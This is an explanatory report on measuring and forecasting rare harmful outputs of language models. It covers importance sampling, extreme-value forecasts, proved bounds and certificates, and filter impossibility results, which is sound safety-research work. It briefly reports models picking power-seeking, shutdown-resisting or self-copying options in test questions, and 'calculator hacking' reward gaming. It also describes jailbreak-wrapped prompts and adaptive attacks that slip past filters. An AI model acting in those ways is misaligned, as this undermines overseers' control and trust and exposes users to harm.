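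This method also gives too low a rate in the example with types A and B. Suppose the model chooses between refusing, type A and type B at one token, and the unsafe copy has the same probabilities as the proposal above. Up to α = 0.4, nearly all the harm the tester sees is type A. Extending a line through the rates at α = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 gives about 1 in 58,000, a sixth of the true rate. Type B overtakes type A only at about α = 0.85, where harm of either kind is too rare to appear in 100 responses. In this simple model, the true curve always bends upwards when there are several kinds of harm, so a line drawn from the unsafe end tends to give too low a rate.

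### What has changed since 2024

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simpler version of the problem. They estimated how often random inputs, such as strings of unrelated words, would make a model choose one particular token next. The models had one, two or four layers and ran at temperature 0. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

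In a comparison of two methods for estimating how often a model produces a rare token, importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both did better than plain counting. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs and estimates the token's probability from the tail of that distribution.

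The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, expects importance sampling to fail in some cases. For example, a model might output the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that nobody knows how to reverse. No feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling estimates the probability as zero. Treating the hash as a random number gives the right answer, 1 in 2^256, without any search. ARC also concedes that single-token behaviour is not a realistic danger, because a filter could block the token.

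Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of whole harmful responses instead of single tokens, which is closer to the harms that filters are meant to stop. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also study rare outputs, but they use a program that changes a text step by step and favours changes that raise a chosen score. When Yang and colleagues tried this approach on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it found none.

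Yang and colleagues train the proposal instead of steering it, by adjusting the model's weights until the rare event becomes common. Most of their events are the appearance of a particular word in the output, because they can calculate its true rate precisely. For words that appear in between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million outputs of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, about 1,100 samples put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of ten of the true rate. Plain counting would need 92 million samples. Training took another 38,400 samples per event, so the method saves computing time only for very rare events. For one three-word sequence with a rate of about 1 in 10,000, it needed more computing time than plain counting.

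That training relies on a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, such as the probability of the word. No comparable signal has been shown to work for harm that only a judge can recognise.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's importance sampling often fails to find any input that produces the rarest tokens, and so returns zero. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for a zero, so they adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using the true rates, which a tester in practice doesn't know.

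Parulekar and Liu propose a scoring rule that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into stages, treating a chance of 1 in a million as, for example, six successive chances of 1 in 10. This estimator often did best when both kinds of error were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, as they would be for a safety filter, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better.

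### What the methods need, and why they cannot show zero

Importance sampling needs the exact probability of each response under both models, and steering needs access to the activations. Logit Path Extrapolation needs the full logits of both models at every token. The company that built a model has all of this, but outside testers using a commercial service usually don't.

Both methods also depend on a reliable judge, because a single harmless response wrongly judged harmful can dominate the estimate if it has a large weight. Each estimate applies only to the prompt as worded. Importance sampling estimated Qwen2.5-7B's harm rate at exactly zero for the request about making someone feel inferior, but at 14 percent for one rewording.

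A tester can include a safety filter in the calculation by counting only the harmful responses that the filter lets through. The weights correct for differences in how often a less safe model and the original give each harmful response. But the less safe model has to produce the responses that the filter misses, and these may be unlike the harmful responses that the tester used to choose that model.

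An estimate of zero means only that no harmful response came up in the sample. If k responses from the proposal are all clean, then by the rule of three the proposal's harm rate is below about 3/k. To bound the target's harm rate, the tester also needs W, the largest weight any harmful response could have. Since p(x) is at most W × q(x) for every harmful response, the target's harm rate is below about 3W/k.

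If the tester flips a coin before each response to decide whether the target or the unsafe model writes it, the importance weight W is at most 2. In that case, 1,000 clean responses limit the target's rate of harm to 0.6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if all 1,000 came from the target. If the tester instead mixes the models at every token, with a 10 percent share for the target, W can grow by a factor of up to 10 with each token. After five tokens W can reach 100,000, and the limit is far above 100 percent. Importance sampling therefore saves samples when it finds harm, but a clean result from it is weaker evidence about the target than a clean result from plain sampling.

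Logit Path Extrapolation can't return zero, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale never reaches zero. When fewer than two of the blended models comply at least once, the method assigns a default rate of 1 in a million.

A response correctly judged harmful disproves a claim that the target's harm rate is zero, even if the unsafe model wrote the response. This is because the harm rate is at least the probability that the target gives to that exact text.

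## Forecasting from a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

The estimates in the previous section cover one prompt at a time. A service receives many different prompts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 is usually more dangerous than any of the 1,000 in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them Anthropic researchers, try to predict how large this difference is, using tests in which the model never failed.

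Researchers make these forecasts by measuring each query's elicitation probability instead of recording a pass or a fail, then studying how fast the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose n queries reach the model, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the highest of the n probabilities.
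- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50 percent. It counts queries that produce the behaviour routinely.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one response, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 probability of producing the behaviour, the worst-query risk is 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency is zero at any higher threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63 percent. If one query has a probability of 60 percent and all the others have zero, the aggregate risk and the worst-query risk are both 60 percent. The second case is worse if attackers are involved, because whoever finds that query can send it again and share it.

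All three measures depend on the upper end of the distribution. Define Q(n) so that one query in n has an elicitation probability of at least Q(n). Q(n) is then the forecast worst-query risk for n queries. The behaviour frequency is 1/n′, where Q(n′) equals the threshold. For aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment, taking common queries from the test data and rarer ones from the forecast.

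### The Gumbel-tail method

A test of 1,000 queries contains no direct information about a one-in-100,000 query. To fill the gap, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. The Gumbel type arises when the tail thins out roughly exponentially, the Fréchet type when the tail is heavier, and the Weibull type when the values have a hard upper limit.

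The method first converts each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p, from −2.6 at 1 in a million to 0.37 at 50 percent. If the scores have a Gumbel-type tail, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative. One query in n reaches the score ψ(n), so that share is 1/n, and solving for the score gives

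ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The highest scores therefore rise linearly with ln n. The tester fits a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test, extends the line to the number of queries expected after release, and converts the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Jones and colleagues justify the Gumbel type by analogy. A model's average error, measured as −ln p, falls as a power of the amount of computation used to train it. Sending more queries and keeping the worst is also a kind of search, so −ln p for the worst query might fall as a power of n. This analogy is a reason to try the line, but only data can show whether it holds for a given model and set of queries.

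### A worked example

Suppose the top 1 percent of test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1 percent at least 1 in 10,000. For these two probabilities, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by two thirds. The remaining rows extend this pattern.

| Number of queries | −ln p of the worst query | Worst-query risk |
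|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

If the line holds, a tester who draws one response to each of 1,000 such queries will get a clean result 99.9 percent of the time. Over 100,000 queries the aggregate risk is about 12 percent, well above the worst-query risk because many other queries also have a small chance of getting past the filter.

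The rule of three would show only that the average harm rate is below 3 in 1,000, which allows up to 300 harmful outputs in 100,000 queries. The forecast puts the expected number at about 0.13. This is far more informative, but it depends on an assumption about the tail that the bound does not need.

The line also never levels off. In this example the worst query would succeed half the time once the service had received about 2.4 billion queries. Researchers can use a fitted line of this kind to forecast how soon a model will fail, but not to show that it never will.

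### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The researchers usually defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would write one particular sentence containing the answer, which they could calculate without sampling.

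They then split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and compared the forecast for each deployment set with its actual worst query. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives each method's error as a factor, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The last row comes from a separate experiment on misaligned actions.

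| Forecast | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous substances | 50 times | 240 times |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous substances | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances | 19 times | 330 times |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 11 times | 12,500 times |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

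The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average error almost fivefold but barely reduced the log-normal method's.

The probability that a model outputs one exact sentence is a poor measure of harm, since the model can give the same information in many ways. Jones and colleagues therefore also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and counting those that contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with 3 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When worst-query risk rose from below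 50 percent in the test to above 50 percent in deployment, the method predicted this three times out of four.

That is the most realistic of the tests, but also one of the easiest. With 100 responses per query, the lowest nonzero probability a tester can record is 1 in 100, so the scores cover a much narrower range. The deployment sets also stopped at 10,000 queries.

### Misaligned actions and red-teaming budgets

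The second experiment was about models acting against their developers' wishes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Jones and colleagues then gave the model two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Each system prompt counts as one query, and its elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the bad option.

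The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had pushed the model above 50 percent, the errors were closer, at 14 points against 18. For averages over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's choice between two written options may also be a poor guide to what it does when it acts freely.

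The third experiment tested whether forecasts could help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on many attack queries from a cheap model or on fewer, better ones from an expensive model. In 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecast correctly identified the option that led to the higher worst-query risk 63 percent of the time. Always choosing the option that was better more often would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time. In one case the expensive model's queries were better and improving faster, but the forecast correctly ranked the cheap model higher because that model could write ten times as many.

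### Forecasts from estimated harm probabilities

Angell and colleagues replace the single fixed sentence with an estimate of the chance of any harmful response, which they get from importance sampling. They take the 7,725 rewordings from their earlier experiment, use 30 percent as a test set and treat the rest as queries seen after release. The forecast is the probability that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above a threshold τ:

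1 − F(τ)ⁿ

F(τ) is the share of test queries whose harm probability is at or below the threshold τ. If 1 percent of the test queries have a harm probability above 10 percent, then F(0.1) is 0.99, and the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds that threshold is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Angell and colleagues found that such forecasts closely matched the results on held-out rewordings at different thresholds.

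This version needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it can't extrapolate beyond the test. If no test query exceeds the threshold, F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n, so the tester still needs the rule of three. The held-out set was also only 2.3 times as large as the test set, and if the researchers split individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request had versions in both. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but weak evidence about new requests. Angell and colleagues suggest using their estimates in Jones and colleagues' method, which would combine a better measure of harm with a forecast that extrapolates beyond the test.

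A related forecast deals with attackers who repeat themselves. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, predict the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get answered within N attempts each. They assume that the success rates of the different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From the share A(n) answered within n attempts, the forecast is

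A(N) = 1 − (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)^α

where α comes from fitting the distribution to the test. If 60 percent of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84 percent. Forecasts from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, against 12 for a simple baseline. This formula, too, has no safe floor, since A(N) approaches 100 percent as N grows. Feng and colleagues warn that the fit describes one set of requests and may change with another.

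### What ten points can show

The ten highest scores from a test of 1,000 queries cover the range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. A forecast for 100,000 queries extends the line to 1 in 100,000, which is twice that distance again on a log scale, so a small error in slope becomes a larger error in the forecast. In the worked example, if the top 0.1 percent of queries had started at a risk of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, a line through the two points would put the worst-query risk at 100,000 queries at 18 percent instead of 1.7 percent.

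Ten points are also too few to show whether the Gumbel type is the right one. The three types differ in their tail index, which is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet and negative for Weibull. By a standard formula, an estimate of the index from ten points has a margin of error of about ±0.6 when the true value is zero.

Even a fit to 100 points can mislead. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) measured the toxicity of a small model's responses to 2,000 prompts and fitted the top 5 percent. Adding random noise to the model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28, a large effect, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. On the larger sample, after a change of scale, the tails of four models had indices between −0.18 and 0, close to the Gumbel type. This supports the assumption of Jones and colleagues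 only mildly, because Zhou studied the toxicity of responses on a different scale, not elicitation probabilities.

### Kinds of query that the test never sampled

The forecast can also fail because the test is too small to include the worst kind of query. Suppose that, in the worked example, 1 query in 10,000 belongs to a type that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case the forecast for 100,000 queries is still 1.7 percent. A deployment of that size will contain about ten such queries, so the true worst-query risk is at least 50 percent. The forecast is about 30 times too low even though both sets of queries come from the same distribution, which satisfies the method's formal condition.

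In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) looked for this problem in 85,601 real prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The risk score was the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model.

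Those figures come from the deployment size at which each model's forecast did worst. Also, 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. In a similar experiment on the same collection, each deployment was ten times the size of the test. The forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000, so the direction of the error depends on test size as well as the model.

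Schwarzer and Niekum also explain why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,000 event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is about a 1-in-1,800 event. This error usually makes the forecast rise too fast. A company can't rely on the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size varies with the shape of the tail and a type of query missing from the test can easily outweigh it.

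Their remedy is to train the model until the forecasts become accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, earlier attempts left the models replying mostly in asterisks, but a gentler form of training cut the error about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

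Pernice and Aranguri, who developed Logit Path Extrapolation, note in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the spread of prompts in a dataset more than the model's behaviour in any one situation. If so, a tester can't apply a line fitted to one collection of prompts to another.

### Real traffic and adaptive attackers

Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the queries after release differ from those in the test. They hope that past usage or a small trial release will supply representative queries. OpenAI has some evidence on whether past usage does so for ordinary users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used the rate of bad replies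 as a forecast. This method counts failures directly, without fitting a tail, but it also assumes that queries after release will resemble those in the test.

For GPT-5.4, the worst of 20 forecasts was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training process, which the researchers expected in 1.7 replies per 100,000 and found in 35.2. Differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, caused most of the large errors. When Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the change in users' conversations, the largest error was a factor of about 2.5. So for everyday use, the queries sent to one model are a fair guide to those sent to the next.

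The forecast doesn't hold for attackers who adapt. The 1.7 percent in the worked example applies to 100,000 queries written the same way as the first 1,000, not to queries from an attacker who keeps rewording the most promising one.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove that test and deployment scores can have almost identical distributions by common statistical measures and still have worst cases arbitrarily far apart, if the deployment is large enough. When they drew the test prompts in the password game only from the mildest type of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training corrected most of the error, but only because they had samples of the deployment prompts, which a company preparing a release can't have for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

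## Bounds that are proved instead of sampled

Every rate, bound and forecast so far depends on a sample, so an unlucky sample could make it wrong. Anyone who can read a model's token probabilities can prove limits on its behaviour by adding those probabilities up. Researchers have proved a minimum probability that a model answers a particular prompt harmfully, and a maximum probability that a system produces a particular text, whatever the user types. Nobody has proved that a general-purpose model never produces harmful output, and that claim is false for a standard model with no truncation and no filter.

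### Why the harm rate is rarely exactly zero

The softmax function converts a model's logits z, its scores for the possible next tokens, into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here T is the temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of any number is above zero, so every token gets a positive probability. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so for any prompt, every text that can be built from the vocabulary has some chance of appearing, including complete instructions for a weapon.

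Lowering the temperature does not change this. A token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token has a probability of at most 1 in 485 million at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the gap effectively doubles to 40 points, and the probability drops to at most 1 in 235 quadrillion, which is still not zero. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero, but softmax remains the standard choice.

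The argument shows that the harm rate is above zero but not how far above. The rate is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful texts, and a single text may add almost nothing to it. For example, a 100-token text whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 10^−300, and nobody will ever see it.

### What truncation changes

Many services discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The system rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps and sets all others to exactly zero.

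In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and measured how often truncation would have excluded the token the writer chose. Top-k truncation excluded about 8 percent of tokens at k = 50 and 18 percent at k = 10. Top-p truncation at p = 0.9 also excluded about 8 percent. If exclusions were independent, a model truncated at k = 50 could produce only about 1 in 5,000 human-written passages of 100 tokens.

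But truncation removes tokens because they are unlikely, whether or not they are harmful, so the model may still be able to give the same instructions in more predictable words. Rescaling also makes the surviving texts more likely. If the kept tokens hold 92 percent of the probability at every step, a 100-token text made only of kept tokens becomes about 4,000 times more likely.

With k at 1, the system always takes the most likely token, so each prompt has one response (apart from the small effects of batching). The harm rate for that prompt is then either 0 or 100 percent, and reading the response shows which. A harmless response proves that the rate is zero, but only for that prompt. Nobody can try every possible prompt, so the tester still has to sample prompts.

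A filter can also guarantee that some outputs have zero probability. If a rule blocks every output that contains a certain phrase, it follows from the rule itself that users will never see that phrase. But the rule does not block misspellings or translations of the phrase. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification, so a proof can only be about a substitute for harm that a program can check. When the filter is a trained classifier, the harm rate is zero only if the classifier blocks every harmful text that the generator can produce, and nobody can list those texts.

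### Adding up harmful branches

Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible responses to a prompt as a tree, where the root is the empty response and each branch adds one token. They assume that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. Once the judge flags a partial response, they can therefore count its whole probability as harm without exploring that branch further.

Suppose a search finds one harmful partial response with probability 20 in a million and another, on a separate branch, with probability 5 in a million. The harm rate for that prompt is then at least 25 in a million, or 1 in 40,000, because any harm in the unexplored branches can only add to the total.

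The tree is too large to search at random, so Nazeri and colleagues steer the search with a harmful direction in the model's activations, similar to the one used for importance sampling. They calculate it from an unrestricted model's responses to the prompt, 64 harmful and 64 harmless. At each step they extend the partial response that best combines a high probability with activations that point in that direction. If the direction is badly chosen, the search finds less harm and the lower bound is weaker but still true, whereas a bad direction can spoil an importance sampling estimate.

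They tested four prompts, each at five temperatures and with k at 10 and 20, and allowed the search 1,000 tokens each time. For comparison, they used the same number of tokens for ordinary sampling. The table gives the highest lower bound for each prompt and the 95 percent upper bound from sampling at the same settings.

| Request | Model | Proved lower bound on the harm rate | Upper bound from sampling |
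|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to rob a bank | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 in 750,000 | 10% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 in 1.7 million | 4.9% |
| Software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | Llama 3.2 3B | 1 in 23 million | 9.2% |
| Ingredients of an explosive, for a permitted use | Phi-4 | 1 in 33 trillion | 28% |

Sampling found no harmful responses in any of these runs, because 1,000 tokens are enough for fewer than 100 responses. The search shows that all four harm rates are above zero, even though the system kept only the 10 or 20 most likely tokens at each step. In one experiment, the search found an unlikely token that was consistently among the top ten and led to harmful answers whenever the model generated it.

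The two columns are far apart. For the bank robbery request, the true rate could be anywhere from 1 in 750,000 to 1 in 10. The lower bound also depends on how much of the harm the search finds. For the same request, with k at 10, the bound was 74 times lower at temperature 1 than at 0.4, probably because the search found less of the harm, not because there was less of it. For Phi-4 at temperature 0.2, the bound was zero, which means only that the search found no harm.

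These bounds are certain only if the judge classifies answers correctly. For three of the prompts, the judge was a list of three forbidden terms. One flagged answer about the explosive would not help anyone make it, because it listed the explosive itself, under its other name, as an ingredient.

The method can therefore prove that a model fails and give a rough minimum for how often, but it can't prove that a model is safe, because an unexplored branch could contain any amount of harm.

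### Proving an upper limit for short answers

Wadhwa and colleagues also search the tree, but they track clean responses as well as harmful ones. Their program, BEAVER, always works on the most likely response it hasn't yet judged. It keeps running totals of the probability of responses that pass the check, responses that fail it, and responses still unresolved. If 70 percent has passed, 5 percent has failed and 25 percent is unresolved, the failure rate is between 5 and 30 percent. More computing narrows this range, which is valid whenever the user stops.

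The BEAVER experiments tested five open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on toxic language, insecure code and leaks of private email addresses, using prompts that wrapped requests in jailbreak instructions. On toxic language, BEAVER proved Qwen3-4B "safe" on 142 of 300 prompts and "risky" on 54, and left the other 104 undecided. It proved Llama-3.3-70B safe on 1 prompt and risky on 279. Each prompt took about two minutes.

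"Safe" in these results means that at most 10 percent of responses fail the check. Responses were limited to 32 tokens because the number of branches grows quickly with length. For Qwen3-4B on toxic language, the average gap between the two bounds was 22 percentage points. Proving a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would require shrinking that gap to less than 0.01 percentage points, about 2,000 times smaller.

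Unlimited computing could not prove a failure rate of zero if the model can produce even one text that fails the check. That text has a positive probability, so a complete search would confirm that the failure rate is above zero.

### A bound for every possible prompt

The methods above cover only one prompt at a time, but attackers choose their own prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a limit that holds for every prompt. It is meant for services with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot for health questions, that should stay on their subject even when someone tries to jailbreak them.

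Their method, VALID, uses two models. A capable general model L writes an answer y to the prompt x. A small guide model G, which has seen only text on the permitted subject, then supplies the probability G(y) that it would have written the same text. The guide never reads the prompt. If the answer is N tokens long, the system releases it only when

L(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

where the developer chooses the threshold k. Otherwise it discards the answer and tries again, up to T times, before declining to answer.

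A text can reach the user only if L writes it and it passes this check, so the chance of that on one try is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). Over T tries, for any prompt,

P(the system outputs y) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on the prompt, so no jailbreak can raise the limit.

Suppose an off-topic answer has 20 tokens, with k = 2 and T = 1, and the guide gives each token a probability of 1 in 100, so that G(y) is 10^−40. Since 2^40 is about 10^12, the system will output this text with a probability of at most about 10^−28. If a jailbreak makes L likely to write the text, the answer fails the check. If L is unlikely to write it, the answer may pass, but L will almost never produce it. For a 20-token answer on the permitted subject, the guide might give each token a probability of 1 in 4. The limit is then 1, which is no restriction.

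### The cost in usefulness

Emde and colleagues built a medical version from Llama-3-8B and a guide model about 40 times smaller, which they trained on roughly 200,000 question-and-answer pairs from medical research. They used general-knowledge questions and answers as the off-topic set. The system had to reject 15 percent of legitimate medical answers to bring the limit for every text in that set down to 1 in 100,000.

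They also measured the effect on a standard medical quiz, counting an answer as correct only if the system would have released it. The model scored 73.4 percent without any limit, 66.7 percent with the limit at 1 in 100,000, and 47.7 percent with the limit at 1 in 10 billion.

### One text at a time

The limit applies to each forbidden text separately. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 1 in a billion for a service that gets 10 requests a second and can tolerate one response a year from a given set of off-topic texts. To meet that target, the limit would have to cover all the texts in the set combined. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 texts of 20 tokens, and even tiny limits on each can add up to more than 1. Emde and colleagues call the total intractable and instead report the worst case in a finite list of examples.

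The formula shows that the combined probability of all forbidden texts of one length is at most 2^(kN) × T times the guide's probability of writing any of them. In the 20-token example, getting this bound below 1 in 1,000 requires a guide that goes off topic less than about once in 10^15 tries. By the rule of three, showing this by sampling would take about 3 quadrillion responses from the guide, none of them off topic. The proof extends a bound on the guide to the whole system, but someone still has to establish the bound on the guide.

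The limit can't reach zero either, because the guide is itself a softmax model that gives every text a positive probability.

VALID also controls only the subject of an answer. The guide ignores the question, so "Once a year", an acceptable reply about tax returns, may also get through as a reply about how often to shower. Emde and colleagues concede that a small guide often can't tell apart two similar sentences with opposite meanings, so dangerous medical advice in ordinary medical language could pass. A general-purpose assistant has no narrow subject to train a guide on.

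### Certificates that come from sampling

Other researchers use "certified" for statistical results that are not proofs about a model's probabilities. The tester writes a precise description of how to generate prompts at random, draws some, counts the failures and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, the kind that gives the rule of three. In their paper on Lumos, a programming language for writing such descriptions, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that a model will inevitably fail on some prompts because there are so many possible ones, so useful certification has to be about failure rates.

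*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) certifies whole conversations. The researchers took 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, 28 involving chemical or biological weapons and 40 involving cybercrime. For each goal, they had language models write milder related questions, kept 100, and linked those with similar meanings. A random conversation follows the links from question to question. In one version, the simulated attacker moves towards the goal after an answer and switches to a milder question after a refusal.

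These conversations count as independent trials, unlike the probes in a human red-teaming campaign. The questions within a conversation depend on one another, but each conversation is drawn afresh from the same written procedure. The certificate therefore covers only attackers who follow that procedure.

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 conversations for each goal and each kind of attack, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The table gives the median 95 percent interval for the chance that a conversation produces a catastrophic answer.

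| Model | Goals | Attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cybercrime | Random questions, some with jailbreak text | 72.1–93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cybercrime | Adapts to refusals | 19.5–46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical and biological | Adapts to refusals | 0.1–10.6% |
| Nova Premier (Amazon) | Cybercrime | Adapts to refusals | 0–7.1% |

The high intervals are strong evidence of danger. The last row shows the interval from 50 clean conversations. However good a model is, this test can't certify a rate below about 7 catastrophic conversations in 100, which would be unacceptable for any product. Calling the result a certificate does not make it stronger than any other clean result of that size.

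*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same statistics to discrimination. Its method, LLMCert-B, sends a model several prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, with the same randomly chosen text in front of each. A detector checks whether the answers treat the groups differently, and the certificate bounds the probability that the groups are treated alike. The added text may be random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks or slightly altered jailbreaks.

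The certificates describe average behaviour over these additions, not the worst case. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^50 possible additions of ten tokens. If one of them always produced a biased answer and the rest never did, the true rate of bias would be 10^−50 and the certificate would be correct. Anyone who found it could still get a biased answer every time.

### What "certified" can mean

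| Source | What the certificate limits | Prompts covered | Chance that the limit is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Harm rate, from below | One | None |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Rate of rule-breaking, from both sides, in short answers | One | None |
| Emde and colleagues | Probability of one given text, from above | All | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Rate of catastrophic conversations, from both sides | Random draws from a stated procedure | Up to 5% |

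"None" in the last column assumes that the software computes the probabilities correctly and that the judge, where there is one, is right. None of the four certificates puts an upper bound on the total rate of harmful output for every prompt, which a claim that a filter never misses would require.

Proved bounds can be combined with statistical ones. Wadhwa and colleagues proved bounds for 300 randomly drawn prompts per task and then applied Clopper–Pearson to the results. For each of the five models, they found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the adversarial contexts for leaking email addresses were risky, meaning that the model gave out an address from a leaked collection more than 10 percent of the time. The only sampling error in that figure comes from which prompts were drawn, because the bound for each prompt is proved.

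### A theorem about filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some language models, no efficient prompt filter can catch every harmful prompt. The proof assumes that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as researchers believe. An attacker can easily write prompts that draw harmful answers from these models and that no filter running much faster than the model can distinguish from harmless ones. The theorem covers only filters that let ordinary prompts through, since a filter that rejected everything would catch every harmful prompt.

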